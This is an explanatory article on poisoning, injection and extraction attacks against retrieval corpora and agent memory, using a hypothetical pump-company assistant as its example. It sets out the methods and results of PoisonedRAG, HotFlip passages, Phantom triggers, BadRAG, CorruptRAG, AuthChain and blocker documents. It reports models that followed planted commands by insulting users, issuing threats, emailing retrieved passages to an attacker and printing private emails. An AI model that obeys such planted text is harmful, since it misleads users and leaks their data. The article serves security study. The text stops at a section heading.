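# Poisoning, injection and data extraction attacks on retrieval corpora and agent memory stores

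## What are a retrieval corpus and an agent's memory, and who can write to or read them?

A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, which are numbers that stay fixed while people use it. A knowledge store is any collection outside those weights from which software fetches text into the model's input. One kind is a retrieval corpus, a set of documents, such as Wikipedia or a company's wiki, that a system searches for each question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages from such a corpus to help it answer a question. The other kind is an agent's memory. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a browser or an email account, and its memory consists of notes it writes in one session and reads in later ones.

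Attackers come at knowledge stores from two sides. Someone who gets text into the store can change what the model tells other people or does for them, and someone who can question the system, or who steals a copy of the store, may learn what it holds. Research has gone mostly to the writing side. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, classified 64 attack papers: 42 plant content before retrieval and 16 infer or extract private content. (They picked their works from a much longer list of eligible ones, so the split partly reflects their choice.)

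In a hypothetical example, employees at a pump manufacturer use an assistant that searches the company wiki, the contracts and some suppliers' websites. The assistant also remembers things between sessions and can send email. An employee asks it which bank account the company uses to pay a supplier, Norrby Steel.

### From a question to a prompt

Before the user asks a question, software splits every document into passages, often a paragraph or two long. An encoder (a smaller neural network) turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together. The software then stores the passages and their embeddings in an index.

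When the question Q arrives, the retriever, the component that ranks stored texts against a query, embeds it too. In the notation of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, the retriever has a question encoder f_Q and a text encoder f_T, which may be the same network, and it gives each passage T_i a score:

$$S(Q,T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i))$$

Sim is usually the dot product of the two lists or the cosine of the angle between them. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The question is at (0.8, 0.6). A contract passage with Norrby's account number, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A passage on approving invoices, at (1, 0), scores 0.80, and the canteen menu, at (0, 1), scores 0.60. The retriever keeps the k highest-scoring passages, so with k = 2 it leaves out the menu.

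The system then builds a prompt from the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the k passages and the question, and the model uses it to write an answer. Some systems rerank the candidate passages before this step.

The score doesn't measure whether a passage is true or who wrote it. A large corpus also gives less protection than one might expect. One corpus in Zou and colleagues' experiments holds 2,681,468 clean texts, but a planted passage about Norrby's account competes only with the few texts close to that question. Once the passages are in the prompt, the model receives instructions and data as one continuous text. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) count this among the structural weaknesses of agents, because the model may follow a passage that looks like a command.

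### From one session to the next

Short-term memory ends with the session, so attacks that aim to last go for long-term memory. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write its cycle as two equations. The user's input U consists of a query q and whatever document d comes with it, and a writing mechanism W adds to the memory M:

$$M' = M \cup W(U, M)$$

In a later session with input U′, a retrieval mechanism R picks memories and the model G answers with them in view:

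$$y = G(U', R(U', M'))$$

Suppose that in March the employee pastes in an email from Norrby and asks for a summary. The assistant also stores a note that Norrby wants invoices as PDFs. When she asks for a draft invoice in April, R fetches the note and the draft follows it, although the email is no longer in the model's input.

Many real writers also edit and delete memories, which the union sign does not show. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing memory systems under attack, therefore uses a general update operator that takes the old memory and the record of a whole session, including tool results, and returns the new memory. Its agents read memory before a session and write to it afterwards, but other agents read and write more often. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves, plans, acts and writes in a loop within a single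 query. Each tool result becomes the next input to the loop, so a web page the agent has just opened can influence which memories it retrieves next.

Planted text has no effect until the system stores it, retrieves it and uses it. The write rate is the share of attempts in which the system stores the text, the retrieval rate is the share in which it later retrieves the text, and the use rate is the share in which the retrieved text changes behaviour. If each rate counts only the cases that passed the previous stage, the overall success rate is their product, so rates of 90%, 50% and 60% give 27%. Papers use different names for these rates, and "AUR" has at least two meanings. Pulipaka and colleagues use it for use after retrieval. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the complete chain from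 writing to changed behaviour, so the two figures are not comparable.

### How agents store what they remember

Memory designs differ mainly in what does the writing and in how the text comes back.

In the simplest design, the model saves a memory by making a tool call. ChatGPT's older list of saved memories contains separate items of this kind, some saved at the user's request and others that the system selected as useful. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of autumn 2026 a newer version continually updates a broader summary instead. Depending on plan and region, its sources can include past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The Gmail connection matters for security because strangers can send messages to a user's inbox.

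Other systems use a separate manager that monitors the conversation and writes the memories. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-documented example, which is open source. For each new pair of messages, a language model reads a summary of the conversation, the ten preceding messages and the new pair, and extracts candidate facts. The system then looks up the ten stored memories most similar to each candidate, and the model adds the fact, merges it into an existing memory, deletes a memory that it contradicts, or does nothing. A false statement can therefore cause the model to delete a true memory. The manager may also run some time after the conversation, and Pulipaka and colleagues point out that the hostile text has already entered the system by then.

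Note files are a simpler form of memory. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets its Claude models view, create, edit and delete files in a directory. The developer's application stores the files and carries out each operation. Claude looks through the directory before it starts a task. According to Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, uses instruction files that people write and can share with a team through version control, as well as notes that the model writes for itself. Both are loaded at the start of every session. Because this loading involves no similarity search, text planted in one of these files doesn't have to match a query, and it is loaded every session until someone removes it.

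The most elaborate designs connect memories to one another. In *A-MEM* (2025), the system embeds each new note, finds the most similar existing notes and decides whether to link them. Notes carry keywords, tags and a short description, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that a new note can trigger changes to old ones. One planted note could therefore alter the descriptions of legitimate notes, or reach the model through a link when it would have ranked too low to be retrieved by itself. Mem0 has a graph version that stores entities as nodes and relationships as edges, in triplets such as (Norrby Steel, prefers, PDF invoices). When new information conflicts with an old relationship, this version can mark the old one invalid without erasing it, which at least keeps a record of it.

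Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into facts, records of past tasks and reusable procedures. They consider procedures the most dangerous to lose control of, because a stored procedure directs what the model does, whereas a false fact only informs its reasoning.

### Why anyone keeps knowledge outside the weights

A model's own knowledge stops at the date when its training data ends, and developers won't retrain it to update a single fact, such as Norrby's change of bank. With a corpus, someone can edit a page and the next answer will be correct. Xu and colleagues list factual accuracy, easy updating, adaptation to specialist fields and answers that readers can trace to a source among the benefits of RAG. Chhikara and colleagues give another reason for agents to use a memory store: the model's input has a limited length, and months of conversation will exceed any limit.

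Each benefit brings a matching risk. Anyone with edit rights can change the account number as quickly as the clerk can correct it, without touching the model. An assistant that quotes its sources to staff can also quote them to someone who should never see them. Inspection and deletion should help the defender, but they work only partly. OpenAI notes that its memory summary may omit details, that the sources shown under an answer may not cover every factor behind it, and that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. A good record of provenance, meaning where a stored text came from and who or what wrote it, would help with all of these problems, but Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism for it in current agent memories.

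### Who can write, read and observe

Results from different studies are comparable only if their attackers start with the same access. The table lists the usual kinds of access, and a real attacker can have several at once.

| Position | Can write | Can read | Can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous web author | Pages, posts or reviews that a crawler or browsing agent may pick up | Public pages | Usually nothing; can rehearse on a home-built copy |
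| Contributor to a shared corpus | Passages in the corpus itself, until a moderator reverts them | The shared corpus | Answers, if the assistant is public |
| Insider | Internal documents, within their permissions | Documents their permissions cover | Answers and citations, sometimes logs |
| Ordinary user of a shared agent | Their own messages, which the agent may save to memory that serves others | Nothing beyond their own records | Answers and actions in their own sessions |
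| Author of a document the agent reads | One email, file or repository; memory only if the agent stores something from it | Nothing in the store | Usually nothing |
| Querying outsider | Questions only | Nothing directly | Answers, refusals, any citations |
| Thief of the index | Nothing in the live system | Embeddings, and any passages stored beside them | No live answers |

An attacker who posts text on a web page has to wait for a crawler or an agent to visit, while one who sends an email chooses the recipient. Neither needs access to the victim's system. The attacker in Zang and colleagues' study cannot query the system, and develops the text beforehand on local copies of common agent designs. Contributing to a source such as Wikipedia is a surer route. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

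Studies of memory poisoning differ in their assumptions about memory. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, assumed that the attacker could write entries directly to the agent's memory, which Zang and colleagues think is unrealistic for many deployments. Some later attacks work through ordinary conversation but need a memory shared by several users. Dash and colleagues exclude shared memory from their study because they consider it too favorable to the attacker. At the pump company, whether staff share a memory depends on how the agent is configured. If they all do, any of them could write to everyone else's notes.

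An attack is white-box if it uses the parameters of the component under attack, and black-box otherwise. In Zou and colleagues' study, both terms refer only to the retriever. Their white-box attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is plausible because many systems use a published retriever, but still cannot read the corpus or query the language model.

### Six attacks on one assistant

The slowest way to get the pump company's money sent to the wrong account is training-data poisoning, in which an attacker gets the false account number into the data a developer uses to train the model or the retriever. The false number would then be stored in the weights, so correcting the wiki would not remove it. Zou and colleagues consider this attack hard to carry out on components from large technology companies.

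Corpus poisoning means adding or editing documents in the retrieval corpus so that the system gives answers the attacker wants. Here the attacker needs a wiki page that gives the wrong account number and is worded to rank high for the employee's question. *PoisonedRAG* automates the writing of such texts. The page can work without containing any instructions, and in that case a filter that looks for suspicious instructions won't flag it.

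Prompt injection, by contrast, works by instruction. In the indirect form, which is the one that concerns knowledge stores, the attacker hides an instruction in content that the model reads on a user's behalf. For example, a supplier's brochure might include an instruction in white type for the assistant to email out the contract list. The two attacks overlap, since a wiki page can contain a command as easily as a false number. Basic prompt injection has no way to make the retriever fetch the text, so it relies on the user or the agent opening the document.

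Memory poisoning causes an agent to store false facts or hostile instructions that it will retrieve in later sessions. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an email falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that falls for this leaks one invoice. An agent with memory may save the claim as a user preference and apply it to every invoice from then on. The attacker needs only one successful write, whereas an ordinary injection has to be in the model's input each time it is to work.

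In the other two attacks, the attacker only reads. Suppose the company also runs a customer version of the assistant on the same store, and a competitor suspects a recall of one pump model. The competitor could use membership inference, which means deciding from the system's answers whether a given document is in the store. In this case the document is a draft recall notice. The competitor needs a version of the notice, or a good guess at it, and gets only a yes or a no, but that could be very valuable by itself.

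Extraction attacks try to recover stored content, word for word or in substance. Xu and colleagues distinguish attempts to extract one known record, such as Norrby's contract, from attempts to recover as much as possible of a store whose contents the attacker does not know. They exclude cases where a model recites sentences memorised in training. Those leaks come from the model's weights, so emptying the pump company's store would not stop them.

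## How can a few planted documents change an answer?

To change an answer, a planted document has to rank high enough for the retriever to return it, and the model then has to repeat its claim. These are separate problems, and Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied only the first in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They wanted a handful of passages that a retriever would return for almost any question, including ones the attacker had never seen.

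Zhong and colleagues start with an ordinary passage of 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and change it one token at a time to raise its average similarity to a set of sample questions. Testing every possible replacement would take too long, so the program uses the gradient to estimate how much each one would change the score. It then calculates the actual score for the 100 most promising replacements and keeps the best. After 5,000 such steps, the passage is gibberish with a few relevant words, such as "bulls" and "russell" in a passage built for questions about basketball. To cover more subjects, they group sample questions with similar embeddings and build one passage for each group.

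An attack on a question counted as successful if at least one planted passage reached the top 20 results. Against Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages, a single passage succeeded on 84.2% of new questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of questions answerable from Wikipedia. Retrievers trained on labelled pairs were harder to attack. Against ANCE, one such retriever, fifty passages succeeded on 34.3% of the questions. But 500 passages succeeded on at least half the questions against all five main retrievers.

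The passages also worked on other collections. Fifty passages built from Natural Questions succeeded on 94.1% of questions about financial documents. But they almost never worked on other retrievers. The success rate was below 0.5% even between two versions of Contriever, and zero on BM25, an older method that matches words without embeddings. An attacker therefore needs a copy of the victim's retriever.

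The planted passages rank highly partly because their embeddings are unusually long. Contriever scores passages by dot product, which depends on an embedding's length as well as its direction, so these passages score well against nearly every query. When Zhong and colleagues switched to a score that ignores length, the success rate of fifty planted passages fell from 99.4% to zero, although an attacker who knew about the switch would have built different passages.

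Getting a planted passage retrieved does not give the attacker control of the answer. Zou and colleagues later ran the same attack against a complete question-answering system on Natural Questions. The gibberish passages took 99% of the places in the prompt, but the system gave the attacker's answer to only 1% of the questions. Zhong and colleagues also tried starting each passage with a readable conspiracy claim and optimising only the rest. One such passage reached the top 20 results for 11.7% of questions, and planting ten raised this to 59.6%. A person scrolling through those results would soon see the claim, but the test did not have a language model write answers from them.

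### A text in two parts

In PoisonedRAG, the attack by Zou and colleagues, the attacker picks M questions, chooses a wrong answer R_i for each question Q_i, and plants N texts per question. Call the clean corpus D, the set of all planted texts Γ, and the k passages that the retriever returns E. The attacker's problem is then:

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\,E(Q_i;\,D\cup\Gamma))=R_i\big]$$

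The bracket is 1 if the model gives the wrong answer R_i and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the attack success rate (ASR). This attacker cannot maximize it directly, because they cannot read D or query the model. Even an attacker with the model's weights would need a lot of computation to search through possible texts this way.

Zou and colleagues therefore replace the problem with two conditions that each planted text P should meet by itself. The retrieval condition is that P is among the k passages returned for the question. The generation condition is that the model gives the wrong answer when P is the only passage in its prompt. They call both conditions necessary. The retrieval condition is necessary, since a text outside the prompt cannot affect the answer. The generation condition is closer to a good rule of thumb, because a text that works alone can still fail when genuine passages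 are also in the prompt, and several texts that fail alone might succeed together.

The conditions can conflict. A text that only copied the question would rank very high but contain no answer. The attack therefore builds each text P by joining two pieces end to end, written P = S ⊕ I. S gets the text retrieved, and I contains the false answer.

The attacker produces I by giving a language model the question and the wrong answer and asking for a passage of about 30 words that supports that answer. The attacker then tests the passage by giving it to a model with the question. If the model doesn't give the wrong answer, the attacker generates another passage, up to a limit of 50 attempts. GPT-4 needed between 1.2 and 2.7 attempts on average, depending on the question set. In one of the paper's examples, the passage reads like a short news item about Tim Cook becoming head of OpenAI and contains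 no instruction to the model.

In the black-box version, S is the question itself, since little else could be more similar to it. A question also makes no claim, so it doesn't interfere with I. A close match isn't guaranteed, because some retrievers use different encoders for questions and texts, and the false passage dilutes the match. But this method requires no knowledge of the retriever, so it avoids the problem that Zhong and colleagues had when they moved their passages to another retriever. On Natural Questions, it reached an ASR of 95% to 97% with all three retrievers that Zou and colleagues tried.

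In this example, the question is again about Norrby Steel's bank account. The retriever returns three passages, and the attacker has planted three, each giving a false account number. The scores are invented.

| Text | Score with I alone | Returned? | Score with the question in front | Returned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the true account number | 0.96 | Yes | 0.96 | No |
| Planted text A | 0.93 | Yes | 0.99 | Yes |
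| Supplier list | 0.88 | Yes | 0.88 | No |
| Planted text B | 0.86 | No | 0.98 | Yes |
| Page on approving invoices | 0.80 | No | 0.80 | No |
| Planted text C | 0.79 | No | 0.97 | Yes |

When the planted texts contain only the false passages, one of them gets into the prompt, along with the contract that contradicts it. If each planted text starts with the question, they fill all three places in the prompt, and the model never receives the contract, although it is still in the corpus, unaltered.

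In the white-box version, the attacker uses the retriever's parameters to search for a better S than the question:

$$S=\arg\max_{S'}\ \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(S'\oplus I)\big)$$

The search starts with S′ set to the question, then replaces tokens using HotFlip, the gradient method that Zhong and colleagues adapted. Here HotFlip targets one question at a time and leaves I unchanged. Optimising each text takes about 26 seconds, compared with about a millionth of a second for copying the question.

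The extra work improves retrieval, but its effect on the final result is mixed. Zou and colleagues tested both versions with eight language models on three question sets. The white-box version had the higher ASR in 11 of the 24 combinations, the lower in 10 and the same in 3. With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, it raised the ASR from 92% to 99%. With the study's default model on MS-MARCO, a set of questions with a corpus of web pages, the ASR fell from 91% to 90%, although the share of retrieved texts that were planted rose from 89% to 94%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the black-box version sometimes does better because the token swaps slightly damage the text's meaning, and because an intact question helps the model connect the false passage to what the user asked. The swaps also turn the opening words into nonsense that a human editor would notice. Swapping in only synonyms makes the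 text more readable, but takes more than a minute per text.

### The experiment and its results

Zou and colleagues used three question sets, each with its own corpus. Natural Questions has 2.68 million passages and HotpotQA has 5.23 million, both from Wikipedia, while MS-MARCO has 8.84 million. HotpotQA's questions need facts from more than one article. The researchers drew 100 closed questions from each set, such as the release date of a phone, in ten random batches of ten. GPT-4 invented a wrong answer for each question, and the researchers checked by hand that it was wrong. They planted five texts per question, and the retriever, Contriever, returned five passages. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, wrote the answers. Without an attack, this system correctly answered 70% of the Natural Questions sample, 80% of HotpotQA and 83% of MS-MARCO.

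An attack counted as a success if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply. The black-box version reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. With the other seven language models in the study, the ASR stayed between 88% and 98%. Small differences between these figures are inconclusive, because with a sample of 100 questions an observed 97% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The attack remained effective on a larger corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, with ASRs of 95%, 100% and 94% on the same three question sets.

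String matching is a crude way to score answers, so the researchers also read the replies on Natural Questions themselves. They judged 98% of the attacks on PaLM 2 successful, compared with 97% by string matching. For GPT-4 their figure was lower, at 92% compared with 97%. Some of the planted texts had placed their false claim "in an alternate universe", and in an example that Zou and colleagues print, GPT-4 repeated this and then also gave the true answer. String matching counted that reply as a success. It also missed a successful attack because the reply said "two" and the target answer was "2". For one weaker model, the white-box success rate fell from 96% to 88% when people read the replies, so the automatic scores are probably a few points too high for some models.

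The comparison with other attacks shows more about the mechanism. Zou and colleagues gave each attack five texts per question under the same conditions.

| What the attacker plants | Places held out of five, Natural Questions | ASR, Natural Questions | ASR, HotpotQA | ASR, MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 5.0 | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| Gibberish made for the retriever, as in Zhong and colleagues | 4.95 | 1% | 1% | 3% |
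| Gibberish made for a language model | 0.0 | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| The false passage alone (I) | 2.4 | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| An instruction to give the wrong answer, including the question | 3.65 | 62% | 93% | 71% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 4.8 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 5.0 | 97% | 94% | 90% |

The paper's F1 score shows how many of the returned passages are planted. F1 combines precision (the share of returned passages that are planted) and recall (the share of planted texts that the retriever returns). With five planted texts and five returned passages, precision and recall are equal, so F1 equals them too. An F1 of 0.96 therefore means that an average of 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 of the five returned passages are planted, and the prompt typically contains no genuine passage.

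The question alone and the two kinds of gibberish fail almost completely because each lacks one condition. The researchers optimised one kind of gibberish to make a language model give the wrong answer, but the retriever never returned it. The false passage alone succeeds 69% of the time on Natural Questions, even though its F1 of 0.48 means it fills only 2.4 places. The retriever sometimes returns a plausible false passage about the right subject because it uses the same names and words as the question.

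On HotpotQA, putting the question in front of the false passage adds nothing, since the passage alone already takes 99% of the places and succeeds every time. HotpotQA's questions tend to name several people or things, and a passage that answers one will probably repeat those names. Someone who knows nothing about embeddings may therefore be able to carry out most of the attack by writing a false but relevant page.

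### How many planted texts does it take?

The number of planted texts N matters mainly in relation to k, the number of passages the retriever returns. In the paper's tests, the ASR rises as N grows until N reaches k, then levels off because the retriever returns only k passages. If k grows beyond N, genuine passages fill the extra places and the ASR falls, but slowly. On HotpotQA, five planted texts among 50 returned passages still produced the wrong answer for 41% of the questions.

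Zou and colleagues also fixed the number of planted texts in the prompt, which removes retrieval from the experiment. On Natural Questions, with five passages in the prompt, one planted text gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 48%, two gave 76%, three 84%, four 90% and five 100%. One planted text gave an ASR of 54% on HotpotQA and 44% on MS-MARCO. So an attack can succeed without a majority of the passages, although a majority makes success much more likely.

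The other four passages in the prompt come from the corpus and need not contain the answer, so the 48% can't be read as the chance that one false passage beats four true ones. The system got 30% of the Natural Questions sample wrong before any attack, and the ASR includes those questions. On some of them, the planted text may have been the only passage in the prompt that offered an answer.

The 69% rate for false passages alone is about ten points lower than these figures predict. If every question had two or three planted texts in the prompt, averaging 2.4, the rates of 76% for two and 84% for three would give about 79%. One reason for the gap could be that the planted texts are unevenly spread, with five in the prompt for some questions and none for others. Each text may also be less persuasive without the question in front, as the researchers suspect from their white-box results. Their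 published averages do not separate the two effects.

The attack still fails in two ways. Sometimes a genuine passage gets into the prompt and the model answers from it. In the paper's example, GPT-4 gives the right author of a Christmas carol even though one planted text names the wrong author, because a clean text names the right one. In other cases, the planted text accidentally contains the true answer. For a question about a chemical ion, the generated passage said that what people normally call the acetate ion now has another name, and GPT-3.5 answered "acetate".

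The attack has little effect on other questions. Zou and colleagues tested it on 1,000 untargeted questions from Natural Questions. Black-box texts appeared in the prompt for 0.3% of them and changed no answers. White-box texts appeared for 0.9% and changed 0.4% of the answers. Zhong and colleagues wanted the opposite effect. The narrow effect makes the attack hard to notice, because routine checks of answer quality would find nothing wrong unless they happened to include the target question. It also means that attackers have to write new texts for each question they target.

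### What the set-up takes for granted

The attack assumes that the attacker knows the exact question in advance. That is reasonable for some questions. Many people will ask an assistant which account to use to pay Norrby Steel, for example, and they won't phrase it in very many ways. Rewording the questions lowered the ASR in the paper's own tests, but most of it remained. The attack is harder against an agent that writes its own search queries. Zou and colleagues tried the black-box attack on a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and searching, and the ASR dropped to 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. They don't explain the drop, but a likely cause is that the agent's search terms differ from the user's question and that it can search again.

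More elaborate question-answering systems gave limited protection. Zou and colleagues tested Self-RAG, in which the model decides when to use retrieved passages and criticises its own answers, and CRAG, which first checks the quality of the passages. The black-box ASR on these systems was 73% to 87%. Relevance checks are poorly suited to stopping this attack because the attacker writes the texts to be as relevant as possible.

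The planted text also has to reach the index in one piece. In the experiments it goes into the database as a finished passage, but a real system may split a web page into passages, a step called chunking, and separate the question from the false claim that follows it. In the comparison above, the question alone almost always failed, and the false passage alone did much worse than the whole text on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, though not on HotpotQA. A reranker, which reorders the candidates before the model receives them, is another obstacle. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing attacks "degrade severely after chunking and reranking". The same paper introduces an attack optimised for both steps that succeeds much more often than the older ones, so these steps offer much less protection against an attacker who plans for them.

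The answers are short facts with one correct value, so success is easy to count. The results don't show how far a few texts could skew a long comparison of suppliers or a summary of a dispute. The paper's closest test is fact-checking, where the system decides whether passages support or refute a claim. The black-box attack success rate in that test was 97%.

The prompt also favours the attacker. Under the system prompt that Zou and colleagues print, the model must answer from the passages, or say it doesn't know if they don't contain the answer. Operators use such prompts because they want answers from the company's documents, not from what the model learned in training. A model that follows the prompt will repeat a false passage even if it would have answered correctly from its training.

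### Newer retrievers and models

The language models in these experiments are all from the 2023 generation, so the 97% describes models of that period. The retrievers are older still. Gradient attacks on newer retrievers have needed more steps but still work. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) includes a HotFlip attack on Multilingual E5, a retriever from 2024, using Natural Questions. Without a defence, the reported success rate was 16% after 30 rounds of optimisation, 78% after 60 and 90% after 100.

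Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) provide a close comparison for language models in *DenialRAG*, which reran PoisonedRAG and other attacks on eight models from four vendors, but with one planted text per question instead of five. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) had adopted the same limit on the grounds that it makes an attack more feasible and harder to notice. Results from such a rerun should be compared with the 44% to 54% that one planted text achieved in 2024, not the 97% for five. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that success depended heavily on the model, and that different attacks lost effectiveness at different rates from one group of models to another. They expect texts that merely assert a false answer, as PoisonedRAG's do, to be less effective on frontier models, which may check retrieved claims more aggressively against what they learned in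 training. That check could help with a question about who wrote a Christmas carol, but not with one about Norrby's account number, which no model would have learned.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested a different poisoning attack on recent models, with only 15 trials per model. The attack succeeded in 7 trials on GPT-5.3, 9 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 on Llama 4. With 7 successes in 15 trials, the true rate for GPT-5.3 could be anywhere from about 21% to 73%, so the results don't establish whether it is more resistant than Claude. They do show that planted text can still succeed against a recent model in a good share of attempts.

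## What else can planted documents do, and when do they fail?

PoisonedRAG produced its intended wrong answer only about half the time when it planted one text per question instead of five. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why a single false text often fails. Language models tend to favor answers that several retrieved passages share and answers that match what they learned in training. Two newer attacks get around both problems with a single document that also gives the model a reason to disregard the other passages.

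### A false correction

CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, presents the false answer as a correction. The planted text starts with a copy of the question, as in PoisonedRAG, followed by claims that the true answer is outdated and that the latest data support the false one. The attacker must know the true answer, but can usually get it by asking the system. In a second version, a language model rewrites the correction as a short, fluent statement, which is meant to change the answers to related questions too.

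The researchers planted one text for each of 100 questions from each of the three question sets that Zou and colleagues used. The two versions of CorruptRAG reached an ASR of 84% to 98% with four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. PoisonedRAG's black-box version, also limited to one text, reached 52% to 83%. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five had little effect on CorruptRAG's success. PoisonedRAG becomes less effective as genuine passages fill the prompt, but CorruptRAG's planted correction applies to every passage that gives the true answer, which is probably why adding more of them weakens the attack so little.

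A planted correction is also hard to tell from honest text. On Natural Questions, a language model that checked for injected instructions caught 95% of texts that openly ordered a wrong answer, but only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts. At the pump company, a planted note might state that Norrby Steel has closed its old bank account and give a new number. If Norrby Steel really had changed banks, there would be the same kind of note, and an assistant that ignored it would keep quoting the closed account.

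### Borrowed authority

AuthChain, the attack by Chang and colleagues, relies on authority instead. GPT-4 first breaks the question into what the user wants to know, the people or things involved and the relationships between them. It writes a passage that gives the false answer, checks that the passage covers all of these elements and adds any that are missing. Then it adds an endorsement from an institution suited to the subject, with a recent date. Covering every element matters most for questions that connect several facts, because a genuine passage often contains only one of them.

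Chang and colleagues used the same 300 questions as Zou and colleagues and planted one document per question. The retriever returned it in the top five for 91% to 98% of the questions, depending on the question set. The ASR ranged from 74% to 90% across six models, the newest of which was a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. The passage and the endorsement text worked better together than either did alone. With GPT-4o on MS-MARCO, the ASR was 84% for the two together, 54% for the passage without the endorsement, and 47% for the endorsement text alone.

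Rewording the questions changed the ASR by six points at most, but earlier conversation had a larger effect. With GPT-3.5, AuthChain's ASR fell from 74–90% to 54–61% when three rounds of discussion on the same subject came before the question. Chang and colleagues suspect that the earlier discussion supplies evidence for the correct answer. Most tests of poisoning include no earlier conversation, so they may overstate the ASR in a long chat.

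### Documents that wait for a word

CorruptRAG and AuthChain both require the attacker to know the question in advance. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) requires only a trigger, which is one word or name likely to appear in the question. The planted document enters the prompt only when a user's question contains the trigger.

Repeating the trigger many times in the document didn't work, as the retriever never returned it. The researchers therefore took n questions without the trigger, made a copy of each with the trigger t added, and used HotFlip to search for a text p that minimises

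$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}(E_p,E_{q_j})-\mathrm{Sim}(E_p,E_{q_j\oplus t})\Big]$$

where E stands for an embedding. The first term falls as p moves away from the ordinary questions, and the second grows as p moves towards the same questions with the trigger. The two questions in each pair differ only in the trigger, so a low value of L means that the document's score depends on that word. The document also contains a command to the model. If the model won't follow it, a second gradient search adds tokens that make it comply, which requires the model's parameters as well as the retriever's.

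Chaudhari and colleagues tested each trigger on 25 MS-MARCO questions that naturally contain it, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. When the planted command was to attack a brand or celebrity, the share of hostile answers rose from zero to between 80% and 96%. Commands to abuse the user worked less often, with Vicuna-7B producing insults 52% of the time and Llama 3 8B producing death threats 28% of the time. In another test, Llama 3 8B had an email tool, and the planted command was to send the retrieved passages to the attacker. The model used the tool for 64% of the questions, although none of them asked for an email.

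The researchers also tried the attack on ChatRTX, an NVIDIA application that answers questions from files on the user's computer. They did not know which retriever it used, so they built the document with Contriever. ChatRTX still retrieved the document and followed its instructions, and in one case printed private emails from the store. These were single demonstrations without a success rate, but they show that the attack can work on a system whose retriever the attacker does not know. Zhong and colleagues' passages, by contrast, had almost never worked on a second retriever.

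*BadRAG* (Xue et al., 2024) extended the trigger from a word to a subject. According to the survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025), the attacker collects terms associated with the subject, such as "Red States" and "Pro-Life" for the Republican Party, and optimises passages to be close to questions with those terms and far from all others. With these passages in place, GPT-4's refusal rate on the targeted questions rose from 0.01% to 74.6%. In a separate test of slanted answers, the share of its responses that were negative rose from 0.22% to 72%.

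### Refusals and slanted answers

Refusal is the easiest of these effects to produce. All four models tested in Phantom refused on command without the second gradient search. Chaudhari and colleagues believe this is because RAG systems already tend to decline when they are uncertain. That tendency also means the refusal rates under attack overstate the attack's effect. The models refused 67% to 100% of questions about iPhones, Netflix or Spotify with the attack, and 7% to 57% without it. For Spotify questions, the attack raised Vicuna-7B's refusals from 16% to 100%, but Gemma-7B's only from 57% to 67%.

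*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2025) is about blocker documents, which make a system refuse a question that its corpus could answer. Chang and colleagues say the method combines token optimisation with injected instructions. Users may not suspect an attack, because a refusal contains no false claim to check and they are used to assistants that don't know the answer. If someone planted a blocker for questions about a pump recall, customers might conclude that there had been no recall.

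Other attacks try to change the stance of answers on a whole topic. Xu and colleagues list FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG as examples. The attacker knows the topic but has to prepare texts without knowing the exact questions people will ask. Xu and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including GASLITE, which optimises texts to rank high for unseen questions about a concept, and MIRAGE, which generates likely questions from different kinds of imagined users.

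Success is harder to define for a change of stance, because the question has no single correct answer. Phantom's hostile answers were easy to count because the planted command was for the model to begin by saying it hated the brand, which any user would notice. Someone who wants to turn buyers against a competitor would prefer a mildly unfavourable comparison, and the 96% doesn't measure how often a planted document could produce one.

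### When the store is a graph

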